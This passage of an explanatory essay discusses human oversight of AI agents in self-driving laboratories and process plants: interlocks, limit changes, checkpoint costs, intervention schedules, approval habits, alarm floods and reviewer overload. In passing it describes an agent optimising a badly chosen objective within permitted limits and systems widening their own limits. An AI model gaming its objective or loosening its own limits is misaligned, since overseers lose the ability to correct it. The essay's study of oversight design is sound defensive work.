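Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) used agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, they similarly advise developers not to rely on an agent to enforce physical safety boundaries. If the equipment's firmware or control software doesn't enforce these boundaries, developers should build them into the tools the agent calls. They also recommend giving the agent one command for a complete task, such as taking images at specified positions, instead of separate control of motors and shutters. They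 add that an agent's memory of having received approval must never substitute for the approval record.

In *PUDA* (2026), a control system for laboratory hardware, the agent may choose a named command and fill in the values, but it cannot rewrite the code that drives the device during an experiment. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) instead puts limits such as container capacity, stirring speed and chemical compatibility into a simulation that each plan must pass before execution. The simulation can reject a bad plan early, but this depends on it matching the room. If someone has left a rack in the wrong place, the simulation may miss the problem, while a limit in the hardware still works.

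Process plants separate control from protection more thoroughly. Engineers define a normal operating range and, beyond it, safe operating limits that the process must not cross. Suppose the ordinary controller keeps a reactor near 80 °C, and the reactor becomes dangerous above 110 °C. An alarm at 90 °C gives an operator time to respond, and at 100 °C an interlock stops the feed and opens the cooling valve. The last 10 °C allow for measurement error and for heat that the reaction continues to release after the feed stops. If all this fails, a relief valve or rupture disk can release the pressure without any software.

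The interlock needs to be independent of the controller in practice. If the two shared a thermometer that read 30 °C too low, the controller would overheat the reactor and the interlock would not trip. Engineers therefore prefer to give an important interlock its own sensor, logic and valve. The Toronto budget check is far less independent than this because it runs in the agent's own process. The method check, which runs on the instrument's computer, is more independent. The software controlling the ENEOS distillation column operates inside a plant whose existing interlocks can override it.

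Even an interlock may be too slow for some processes. Flash Joule heating, which makes materials with a burst of electricity, can exceed 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. *Safe-SDL* recommends limiting the available energy in advance, for example with a fuse, so that a mistaken command releases less.

Interlocks protect only against the conditions their designers anticipated, and they sometimes trip when nothing is wrong. People who need to keep production going may then bypass them.

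### Changing a limit during a run

People often have good reasons to change a limit. The chemists in the industrial Suzuki example widened two ranges, and the Toronto researcher decided that a complete set of measurements would be more useful. People are more likely to bypass a system that has no procedure for such changes.

Plants follow a procedure called management of change when they alter a process. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process-safety rule, which applies to sites holding large quantities of hazardous chemicals, requires companies to write down safe upper and lower limits and the consequences of departing from them. Before changing the process, except to replace a part with an equivalent one, a company must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. The company must also tell affected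 workers about the change and train them before the altered process starts.

Ten extra injections hardly justify that much paperwork. But an amendment screen could have recorded the old limit, the new one, the reason and the person responsible, and sent the new limit through the same checks as the original. Anyone who sees a problem should usually be able to tighten the agent's limits, but loosening them should require the same authority as the original approval.

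*Safe-SDL* proposes giving a system more autonomy after it has run without incidents, typically for hundreds of successful operations, and withdrawing it automatically after an incident. This is better than expanding autonomy on a fixed schedule, but a few hundred operations are weak evidence about rare accidents. If 300 independent operations pass without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 1% per operation, at 95% confidence.

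The framework's research agenda extends to systems that widen their own operating limits as they gain experience. The record is even less informative for these systems, because operating within the old limits provides little direct experience of the conditions beyond them. The system would be extrapolating, and someone would need to check its extrapolation before the wider limits took effect.

### What can still go wrong within the limits

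A series of permitted actions can be harmful even though each one passes its check. For example, a reagent can accumulate in a reactor that is slightly too cold for the reaction to start. Each addition is small enough to be allowed, and the temperature stays well below its limit. When the reaction does begin, the accumulated reagent can react all at once and overwhelm the cooling. A temperature limit may trigger too late, so the laboratory also needs to measure or estimate the amount of unreacted material and set a limit on it.

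Compatibility lists have a similar gap. Software can confirm that every pair of ingredients is safe to mix and still miss a hazard when two of them form a product that reacts dangerously with a third. A simulation might catch this, but only if it includes the relevant chemistry.

The software can also be wrong about what is in the flask. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that produced both the intended compound and an unexpected by-product of the same mass. Mass spectrometry did not distinguish the two, so the system continued to the next steps and ended up with a complex mixture. The experiment failed, though nobody was injured. A limit that depends on the identity of a substance is no more reliable than the measurement that identified it. Zhang and colleagues accept that chemical, pressure and biological hazards outside their formal specification need separate controls and human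 approval.

A system can also stay within every limit while pursuing a badly chosen objective. In the Toronto screen, the mixtures containing hypochlorite consumed nearly all the starting material, but the best of them produced only about 7–8% as much dye as the best permanganate mixture. An agent seeking the highest conversion, the share of starting material consumed, could have recommended a hypochlorite mixture while using only permitted wells, the approved method and less than the full budget, so the software would not have blocked it. The Toronto researchers avoided this by telling the agent to look for product formed instead of starting material consumed, which required knowing that the starting material could turn into something other than the dye.

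## Which decisions should wait for a person?

The Toronto campaign needed a chemist's judgement to set its objective. Other decisions are worth a person's attention too, but each one that waits for a person takes staff time and may leave equipment idle. A checkpoint, where work stops until a person decides, is most useful when that person knows something the software doesn't and can still prevent a large loss.

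### What a checkpoint is worth

Suppose a step has a probability p of containing a fault that would cause a loss L. Without a checkpoint, the expected loss is pL. A reviewer who catches a share d of the faults saves pdL on average. The review costs c every time, whether or not there is a fault. The reviewer will also stop some sound steps. A step is sound with probability 1 − p, so if the reviewer stops a share f of sound steps and each false stop costs D, the average cost is (1 − p)fD. The value of the checkpoint is therefore

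V = pdL − c − (1 − p)fD

Take a synthesis with a 5% chance of a fault that would waste $20,000. The reviewer catches 60% of faults, each review costs $100, and the reviewer wrongly stops 10% of sound runs at a cost of $1,000 each:

V = (0.05 × 0.6 × 20,000) − 100 − (0.95 × 0.1 × 1,000) = 600 − 100 − 95 = 405

The check is worth $405 per run. If it comes after the robots have used most of the material, only $4,000 is left to save, so the first term falls to $120 and V falls to −$75. A late reviewer usually knows more and may catch more faults, but even catching every fault would raise the value of the late check to only $5.

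These numbers are invented, and a real laboratory would struggle to estimate some of them, particularly d. The formula can still show how good a reviewer needs to be. In this example, the early check is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than about one fault in five. However, the formula treats each checkpoint separately. A person who answers fifty requests a day may examine each one less carefully, so adding a checkpoint can reduce the value of the others.

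An average is a poor guide to rare catastrophes. Suppose an explosion has a 1 in 100,000 chance and would cost $10 million. With the other numbers unchanged, V is about −$140, so the check isn't worth making under the formula. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, V is about +$400, and the check is worth making. Few laboratories have enough experience to tell those probabilities apart. A laboratory that loses its building also can't recover the loss over its next thousand runs, and the people injured may never have agreed to the risk.

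For losses like these, a laboratory should first decide what probability of an accident it will tolerate, then add protection until it meets that limit. Review can't be the only protection, because a reviewer who catches 60% of faults lets the rest through. Smaller quantities and independent interlocks reduce the danger even when the reviewer makes a mistake.

### Reversibility

Guidance for AI agents often uses reversibility to decide when to ask a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for every irreversible action and more scrutiny for actions that are expensive, unfamiliar or likely to affect other people. In software, the rule about irreversible actions leaves people few decisions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents using the company's Claude models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.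 Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic warns that the averages can hide rare, risky uses.

Applied literally in a laboratory, the same rule would stop almost everything. Experiments permanently alter materials and instruments, so nobody can roll back a mistake as they would a failed computation (*Embodied Science*, 2026). It is more useful to ask whether the laboratory could return to an equivalent position, and how much time and money that would take. A robot can't take back a drop of buffer, but the laboratory can buy more, whereas it can't replace a patient's last tissue sample.

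*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), a paper mainly about AI systems that improve themselves, describes physical experiments that run cheaper tests first, leave the irreversible step for last, and require an operator to confirm that step before it starts.

Pausing a reaction partway through may let an unstable intermediate decompose or heat build up, though pausing before it begins is usually harmless. A checkpoint should therefore come where the process can wait in a safe state.

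### From the objective to the release

| Decision | What a person can know | What can still change | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the result is for | Everything | Little, once per campaign |
| Limits | Known hazards, budget, earlier results | Every planned experiment | Little, once per campaign |
| Protocol | The intended steps, but not how the equipment will behave | Order, quantities, controls | Idle machines if each run waits |
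| First use of a material or machine | Hazard data, specifications, a small trial | Quantity, precautions, whether to use it | Hours or days, once |
| Start of an irreversible step | The present state of sample and equipment | Whether to start | Depends on how long the material keeps |
| Response to an anomaly | Readings and images, often not the cause | The remaining steps and material | Idle equipment, or danger if the process cannot wait |
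| Interpretation | Results, controls and the run record | The conclusion and the next experiments | The next round starts later |
| Scale-up | Small-scale results, with some effects of size unknown | The design, or whether to proceed | Often weeks, but small beside the cost of a failed plant |
| Release or publication | The fullest record | Whether other people rely on the result | Storage, shelf life or a rival publishing first |

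There is a strong case for having a person decide the objective and the limits, because a mistake in either affects every later experiment. A person can settle both with a single approval for the campaign, as the Toronto researcher did. *The future of self-driving laboratories* (Hysmith, Foadian and colleagues, 2024) particularly emphasizes the design of the reward, the score that software uses to determine which results to seek.

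Having a person review every protocol is harder to justify. If each inspection had cost $20, checking all 480 of Ginkgo's plate designs would have cost $9,600 and saved at most the two flawed plates. Both flaws involved incorrect volumes, which software can check at almost no cost. A person's time is better spent approving each new type of protocol once, and again when someone changes it.

When a lab or factory first uses a material or machine, nobody has a fault rate to put into the formula. Reading the specifications helps, but a small trial may reveal more. The person can approve the trial and look at its result before allowing normal quantities. Before an irreversible step, the person should check the actual sample and equipment, since rereading the plan won't reveal that someone has loaded the wrong vial.

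An anomaly raises the question of how many times the system should retry before calling someone. The Toronto agent could remeasure a failed well without asking, which took about seven minutes and used a little of a prepared mixture. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a similar choice for an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either keep searching or ask a busy person. In the model, the agent should search again as long as the expected saving from not asking exceeds the cost of the search. In one example, it asks immediately if submitting a question costs 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60.

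A laboratory robot should usually have a stricter retry limit than this model suggests, because a second attempt to grip a slipping vial may break it, whereas a failed search changes nothing. Human recovery also carries risks. In the faults that Wu and colleagues simulated, an operator could finish an interrupted vial transfer by moving the robot arm in only two directions, but retrieving a fallen vial required all six of the arm's possible movements and carried a greater risk of collision. Someone should therefore decide whether a fallen vial is worth retrieving before an operator attempts it.

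A person should interpret a surprising result before the next round of experiments if that round depends on it. The design in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* lines up each command with video of the robot and the history of each well, so a scientist can look for a physical cause. People can also correct the model used to interpret results. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a search for catalysts that convert carbon dioxide into propylene, in which chemists edited the relationships a model had learned between the materials and their performance. The paper credits this approach with finding a record-performing catalyst in 5 weeks instead of an estimated 60. But the team could also test 30 catalysts in two hours, so it is unclear how much the editing contributed.

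Scale-up should wait for a person because the potential loss grows suddenly and earlier results become less informative. A vessel ten times as wide and ten times as tall holds 1,000 times the volume but has only 100 times the surface to lose heat through. Even the small move from wells to tubes in the Ginkgo project increased the winning mixture's yield about tenfold.

By the time of release, the material is already used up, but L now includes the harm to anyone who relies on a bad product or a false finding. A late check may therefore be well worth making even though it saves no material. Drug manufacturers make batch release a formal decision for this reason. A published error is easier to correct than the harm from a drug that patients have taken, but a correction, such as the A-Lab's, may not reach everyone who used the original claim.

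### A comparison of intervention schedules

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared seven schedules for human intervention in computational research. It used a 23-stage system in which AI agents form hypotheses, write and run code, and draft a paper. The researchers tried each schedule on the same ten machine-learning topics. The resulting papers were scored from 1 to 10, with 5 or more counting as acceptance.

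| Schedule | Where guidance or approval arrived | Valid papers | Mean score | Accepted, of ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Early | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Late | Result analysis, draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Selected | All six early and late points | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Three gates | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
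| Phase boundaries | Eight stages | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step by step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 87.5% for selected intervention, which excludes the two topics that produced no valid paper. Counting all ten topics, the rate is 70%, still the best result. The number of interventions is less certain, because the paper's results table lists 6 for the selected schedule and 23 for step by step, while its text gives 19 and 29.

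Early and late guidance addressed different problems. On one topic, early guidance cut an experiment from 240 combinations to a feasible 60. Late guidance kept the paper's claims in line with its measurements but could not supply missing evidence. Four of the ten runs with only late guidance produced no valid paper. Early guidance alone barely improved the average score, so the results don't support moving every check to the start.

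The topic on cross-validation, a way of testing how well a model handles new data, shows why a warning needs to be able to stop the work. With no intervention, the system compared eight methods and got identical zeros for all eight. A software check flagged the problem, but the run continued and produced a paper that scored 4. The check for invented numbers missed the problem because the zeros were real outputs. Under the selected schedule, the system received guidance to confirm that the methods gave different results, and the paper scored 8.

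The scores are weak evidence about human oversight. The interventions were scripted, with no live reviewers, and each schedule was run only once per topic. Chance can change this system's scores substantially. When the researchers ran the version without intervention three times per topic and kept the best result, its mean score rose from 4.03 to 5.62.

The low score for step-by-step intervention is also puzzling. Each schedule supplied the same guidance at the stages it covered, so the step-by-step runs should have received everything the selected runs did, plus approvals that were mostly uninformative. Liu and colleagues suggest that these approvals added noise. Some of the gap may also be due to chance. Reviewer fatigue can't explain it, because the reviewer was a script.

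The difference between early and late guidance probably carries over to physical laboratories. A reviewer can't add a missing control after the robots have used up the sample, just as late guidance couldn't supply missing evidence. But each computational run used only about $3 to $15 of language-model time, so a researcher could discard a bad one and start again. No run risked an irreplaceable sample, so the comparison gives no direct evidence about where to put a check to prevent such a loss.

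### When approval is only a habit

AutoResearchClaw also has a rule called SmartPause, which pauses the work when the system's estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the researcher's past decisions, so the system pauses more often at stages where the researcher often overrules it and proceeds without a person at stages where approval is consistently high.

This saves time, but a high approval rate can have two different causes. Suppose a reviewer rejects 3% of steps and never rejects a sound one. Perhaps 3% of the steps are faulty and the reviewer catches them all. Or perhaps 20% are faulty and the reviewer catches only 15% of those, so 17% of all steps are faulty but approved. SmartPause would record the same 97% approval rate in both cases.

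Removing the pause would also let the same number of extra faults through in both cases, because the reviewer catches the same number in each. The second stage needs a better check, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it is reliable. Once pauses become rare, the system also collects fewer human corrections that might expose the problem.

Evidence from software developers suggests that people may approve requests out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to carry out individual actions. Most of those actions are probably safe, but when the company gave 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each, only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. With a 13.6% chance of catching a fault, the early checkpoint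 in the worked example would be worth −$59 instead of $405.

Users rejected 39% of the plans the same agent presented for approval. Some of those rejections may have reflected preferences rather than faults in the plans, but they suggest that people engage more with a whole plan than with a command late in a long series. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for a feature that replaces most approvals, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

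*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports relaxing approval requirements when agents have demonstrated reliability. The evidence should come from outcomes, such as repeat measurements, results from known samples or the share of planted faults that someone catches. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes agents that run scientific computing workflows, is more cautious than SmartPause. People must approve every workflow submission, and the developers would want evidence that an action works reliably without human correction before letting it run unattended.

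### The case for fewer human decisions

People cause faults as well as catching them. Hysmith and colleagues list human error, fatigue, variation in technique and low throughput among the limitations of traditional laboratories. *Autonomous catalysis research with human–AI–robot collaboration* (Orouji, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes slow, human-centred trial and error as a constraint on catalyst discovery. If a person must approve each experiment, some of that delay remains even after the laboratory installs robots.

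Software may also be better than people at checking. In Anthropic's test, an automated classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people mostly approved. Anthropic was testing its own product, and a classifier trained on software commands would be of little use in judging an exothermic reaction. But a program can check every plate for a repeated, well-defined fault such as an excessive volume, so it would make little sense to rely on a tired person to catch it.

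People can approve fewer actions without supervising less. Anthropic's study of agent use found that newer users let its coding agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Users sometimes interrupted for reasons other than faults, such as the agent being slow, and the data can't establish whether the experienced users caught more faults.

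The argument for leaving fewer decisions to people is weakest where the search itself may be wrong. Christoph Scheurer and Karsten Reuter of the Fritz Haber Institute in Berlin made this case in a 2025 perspective in *Nature Catalysis*. According to the institute's summary, *Not humans or robots, but humans and robots* (2025), they argue that AI can choose the best experiments within a given framework but can't yet question that framework or redefine the scientific question. They therefore want people to be able to change the structure of the experimental loop while it runs, and AI to respond reliably to those changes.

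In catalyst research, for example, the slowest step is usually testing the material, because researchers need to observe how it degrades over a long period. A laboratory that automates synthesis may make many more candidates without learning much sooner which ones last. Software set to maximise a catalyst's activity in the first hour could keep improving the wrong property. A person has to notice this and decide to develop a new test.

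The claim about what AI can't do has become less accurate since January 2025. AutoDNA's agents already choose their own variables, and AutoResearchClaw can abandon a failed hypothesis and form another. But these systems still work towards a purpose that people gave them, and even if an agent could propose a different purpose, it wouldn't have the authority to adopt it. It makes sense for people to revisit the objective between rounds, when they know more than they did at the start. If each round includes weeks of testing, spending an afternoon on whether the test measures the right thing adds little delay.

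## How many processes can one person supervise?

One person can supervise far fewer processes than their average workload suggests, because problems don't arrive at even intervals. A supervisor with time to spare in an ordinary hour can fall badly behind when several machines need attention at once or one fault sets off dozens of alarms. Reviewers can usually let work wait longer, but they also fall behind if records arrive faster than they can read them.

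### The fan-out estimate

Researchers who study how people work with robots use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work effectively without attention. If NT is the neglect time and IT is the time each intervention takes, then

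fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a laboratory robot runs for 55 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of help. The fan-out is 55/5 + 1 = 12. While the person helps one robot, the other eleven keep running. After an hour, the person has helped all twelve and starts again.

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues used a similar measure, neglect tolerance, to find the maximum number of robots one person can manage. With twelve robots, the person in the example is busy every minute of the day and can keep up only if each robot needs help exactly when the person finishes with the previous one.

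Intervention time is also easy to underestimate, because it includes finding out what happened. If the graduate student whom the A-Lab alerts overnight needs ten minutes for that and five for the repair, the fan-out drops from 12 to 55/15 + 1, or about 4.7. Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that people can operate more robots if the robots tolerate neglect and need little interaction. In a laboratory these aims can conflict, because a robot that has run alone for longer leaves more history for the person to reconstruct.

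Researchers are still refining the estimate. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a model that they describe as more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time.

### When calls arrive at random

A simple queueing model shows what happens without the perfect schedule. Suppose each machine calls for help once an hour on average, at unpredictable times, and a call takes five minutes on average. If λ is the number of calls arriving per hour and μ is the number the person could answer per hour (here 12), the average wait before the person starts on a call is

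W = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

With six machines, W is 6/(12 × 6) of an hour, or 5 minutes. With ten, it is 10/(12 × 2) of an hour, or 25 minutes.

| Machines | Share of the person's time spent on calls | Average wait | Calls that wait over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | Under 2 minutes | 6% |
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 18% |
| 8 | 67% | 10 minutes | 34% |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes | 60% |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all |

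The wait rises so steeply because the person can't use quiet spells to answer calls in advance. With six machines, the person usually has enough free time after a busy spell to clear the backlog, but with ten there is very little.

The model assumes that calls arrive independently, that their lengths vary widely around the average and that the person answers them in order. If every call took exactly five minutes, the average waits would be half as long. The model also assumes that calls arrive at the same rate however many machines are waiting. If each machine instead stops when it calls and can't call again until the person has helped it, the average wait is about 3 minutes with six machines and 7.5 with ten. Even twelve machines are then manageable, with an average wait of about 11 minutes, although each machine spends about 16% of its time waiting.

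What happens to a machine while it waits therefore matters a great deal. A pipetting robot that halts in a safe state loses only output, so its owner might reasonably accept the delay. A slowly overheating reactor may allow ten minutes for someone to start responding. One person supervising ten such reactors would be too late for 60% of the calls. With three reactors, they would still be too late for 6%. That is far too many if the result is an explosion, so the reactors would need interlocks however many people were on duty.

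The assumption that calls arrive independently is probably the least realistic. Machines in one building share power, compressed air, a network and often the same software. If a brief power cut stops ten of them, the last one waits 45 minutes for its repair to start, even if every repair takes exactly five minutes.

### What deserves an alarm

Factories can reduce the number of calls by being strict about what sets off an alarm. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should be relevant to the operator, have a defined response, and sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. A pump that starts on schedule doesn't need an alarm, because the operator has nothing to do. If a cooling pump stops, an alarm is needed as long as the operator has time to start the spare. If the reactor would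 overheat within seconds, the plant needs an interlock instead.

Two documents set the usual limits on how often alarms should sound: ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use engineering equipment. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) draws on both for its targets:

- an average of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator's console;
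- no more than ten alarms in any ten minutes;
- less than 1% of the time in an alarm flood, which begins when alarms come faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes;
- about 80% of alarms at low priority, 15% at medium and 5% at high.

At the target rate, an operator would get about 72 alarms in a twelve-hour shift, three or four of them high priority. The Safety Centre explains the average by assuming that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover. An operator who gave each alarm full attention for ten minutes would have no slack, like the person with twelve machines. Operators can do other work while they wait for a temperature to fall, but the target is better treated as a maximum than as a comfortable workload. The Safety Centre used the third edition of EEMUA's guide. The fourth is *Alarm Systems*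 (2024).

Many plants have been nowhere near these targets. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendations with typical figures from industry:

| Measure | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Most alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Alarms that stay on | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
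| Share at high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

These figures are old, and they are probably approximate because the high-priority share is identical in every industry. But the gap is so wide that moderate errors would hardly matter.

A few badly configured alarms can cause much of the load. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of the alarm activity. One of them sounded 921 times in a week, or about 132 times a day, which is nearly the whole recommended daily total. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed others, which cut the average rate by 26%. Operators had been getting about one alarm a minute, so after the cut they were still getting around seven times the recommended number.

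Alarm floods occur instead when the effects of one fault spread through the process. When a cooling pump fails, for example, the flow drops, then the reactor temperature and pressure rise. Relief valves may open, equipment downstream may lose its feed, and each of these changes can set off several alarms. Even if every alarm is accurate and properly configured, the operator may struggle to find the one that identifies the pump.

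Operators who get too many alarms learn to ignore them. Operators at the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998, routinely did so. The Energy Institute reports that the plant had 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident, and comments that the operators had little choice but to ignore them.

### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Staff spent about five hours trying to regain control of the plant. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a control valve was shut while the control system indicated that it was open. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel but could not leave by the normal route. Once the vessel was full, they escaped through the pressure-relief system into the flare line, which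 could not handle so much liquid. An outlet pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which ignited. The explosion injured 26 people.

According to HSE's investigation, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one every 2.4 seconds, barely enough time to read an alarm, let alone work out its cause.

The operators also had no screen showing an overview of the process. Each alarm concerned one part of the plant, but the important fact was that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. A display comparing the two flows could have shown this despite the false valve reading.

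More staff might not have helped much. They would have had the same screens and the same false reading, and they could easily have duplicated or contradicted each other's work. The alarm flood made a good decision harder, but it was not the only cause. HSE also criticised poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

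The Milford Haven accident shows why quiet periods are a poor basis for deciding how many people a control room needs. HSE (2001) later commissioned a method for judging whether a plant has enough staff to cope with upsets and emergencies. Managers of a self-driving laboratory could likewise assess whether they have enough staff to cope with the hour after a power cut.

### Grouping, prioritising and suppressing alarms

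Software can make a flood of alarms easier to handle by grouping those that probably share a cause. If twelve wells give low readings and were all filled from one bottle, a single message about the bottle is more useful than twelve about the wells. A control system can also mark which alarm came first. The first alarm is often a good clue to the cause, but it can mislead if the sensor nearest the fault responds slowly.

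Prioritising urgent calls shortens their wait, provided they are rare. In the queue with ten machines, the average wait was 25 minutes. If the person finished the current call and then always took an urgent one next, a rare urgent call would wait only about four minutes. This benefit largely disappears in a plant that gives 35% of its alarms high priority. Someone also has to recognise in advance which faults are urgent.

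Suppression keeps an alarm from alerting operators when it is unlikely to be useful, as when a low-flow alarm is on a pump that is out of service. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it temporarily. The IChemE Safety Centre's definition of shelving includes engineering controls, such as a time limit, so that a forgotten alarm doesn't stay hidden.

Suppressing alarms may hide one that operators need. Suppose a refinery suppressed high-level alarms on a vessel whenever its outlet valve was open, on the assumption that the vessel was draining. This might remove many useless alarms in normal operation. But at Milford Haven, where the control system wrongly showed the valve as open, the same rule would have hidden a warning that the vessel was filling. Suppression rules rely on the software having correct information about the plant's state, which is least certain during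 a serious fault.

Operators need to be able to find alarms that the software has hidden. *Principles for alarm systems design* distinguishes filtering, which makes an alarm unavailable, from suppression and shelving, which leave it in detailed displays or on a separate list. An operator who doubts a valve reading can therefore look for a level alarm that the system has suppressed, but not one that it has filtered out. During a flood of alarms, though, few operators will have time to search for hidden ones, so keeping them available helps only if something prompts the operator to look.

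A plant can test a rule before using it. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests applying proposed changes to the alarms of the past month or year to see how much the load would have fallen. The test should also include past accidents and near misses, because a rule that removes 90% of the alarms makes the plant more dangerous if it also hides the earliest useful warning from the operator.

Reducing alarms also can't solve the opposite problem. Someone watching a process that almost never fails may stop paying attention, even with plenty of time to respond.

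### When reviewers fall behind

A reviewer's queue is usually less urgent than a supervisor's, but it can grow for much longer before anyone notices. If a reviewer can properly read 20 records a day and 25 arrive, the backlog reaches 100 records after 20 working days, and each new record waits a week. The laboratory can add reviewers, slow the machines or accept the delay. Otherwise, reviewers have to read less of each record or let some through unread.

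The best-documented example comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. Output meant the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they take effect. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

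The company roughly reached its goal after ten months. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive human review, which He and colleagues define as one with a written comment, fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

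These percentages are shares of a total that had tripled, so the number of substantive reviews still rose by about two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers seem to have a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, so the extra pull requests got a lighter review or none.

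The delays also support this conclusion. Before the increase, nine out of ten pull requests with a substantive review were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays fell because more pull requests skipped substantive review.

The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which suggests that overloaded reviewers were not missing many more faults. After adjusting for how busy developers were, He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

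Much of the earlier human review may have caught little, so the company lost little by reducing it. The automated reviewers may also have caught the faults people missed, or the company may have let its safer changes skip human review. But reversals are a crude measure, because they miss undiscovered defects and code that works but is hard to maintain. Reviewers may also read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the fall in written comments doesn't prove that they paid less attention. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they can't rule out slower damage. Their study is good evidence that review changed under pressure, but weak evidence of how much harm this did.

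A laboratory, which can't undo its work so easily, also has to choose what a person will look at. Checking each of Ginkgo's 29,527 mixtures for one minute would have taken about 490 hours, or twelve working weeks, while checking each of the 480 plates for ten minutes would have taken 80 hours, or two working weeks spread over a six-month project.

Two weeks of review is feasible, but only if someone plans for it. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without a person checking them. A laboratory could go further and stop its robots from starting another plate when the number of plates awaiting review reaches a fixed limit. The robots would sometimes stand idle, which managers may dislike, but reviewers could read properly without falling behind.

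## Can a supervisor take over when the automation fails?

A supervisor who responds to an alarm straight away may still be too late, because they then have to work out what has gone wrong, choose a remedy and carry it out while it can still work.

### How long a takeover takes

Take the reactor from the earlier example, which normally runs at 80 °C, sounds an alarm at 90 °C and becomes dangerous above 110 °C. Leave out its interlock for now, and suppose the cooling pump stops. The reaction keeps producing heat, so the temperature starts to rise by 1 °C a minute. Many reactions roughly double their speed with every 10 °C, and if this one does, the rate of heating doubles too. The time in minutes to warm from T₁ to T₂ is then

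t = (10 / ln 2) × (2^(−(T₁ − 80)/10) − 2^(−(T₂ − 80)/10))

The first 10 °C rise takes 7.2 minutes, the next 3.6 and the last 1.8. Someone who saw the pump stop would have 12.6 minutes before the reactor reached 110 °C, but one who waited for the alarm would have only 5.4.

The supervisor actually has to act even earlier. Suppose a standby pump can remove heat four times as fast as the reaction produces it at 80 °C. The reaction produces heat that fast at 100 °C, which it reaches 3.6 minutes after the alarm. Starting the pump any later won't stop the temperature rising. The invented times below illustrate how two people might fare.

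| Stage | What the person does | At the console | On call at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hears the alarm or reads the message | 0.5 min | 10 min |
| Diagnosing | Distinguishes a stopped pump from a faulty thermometer or a blocked pipe | 2 min | 15 min |
| Choosing | Decides whether to start the standby pump, stop the feed or do both | 0.5 min | 2 min |
| Acting | Gives the commands and checks that they worked | 0.5 min | 3 min |
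| Total | | 3.5 min | 30 min |

The supervisor at the console can take over with about six seconds to spare, but a supervisor at home could do so only if the process could wait half an hour.

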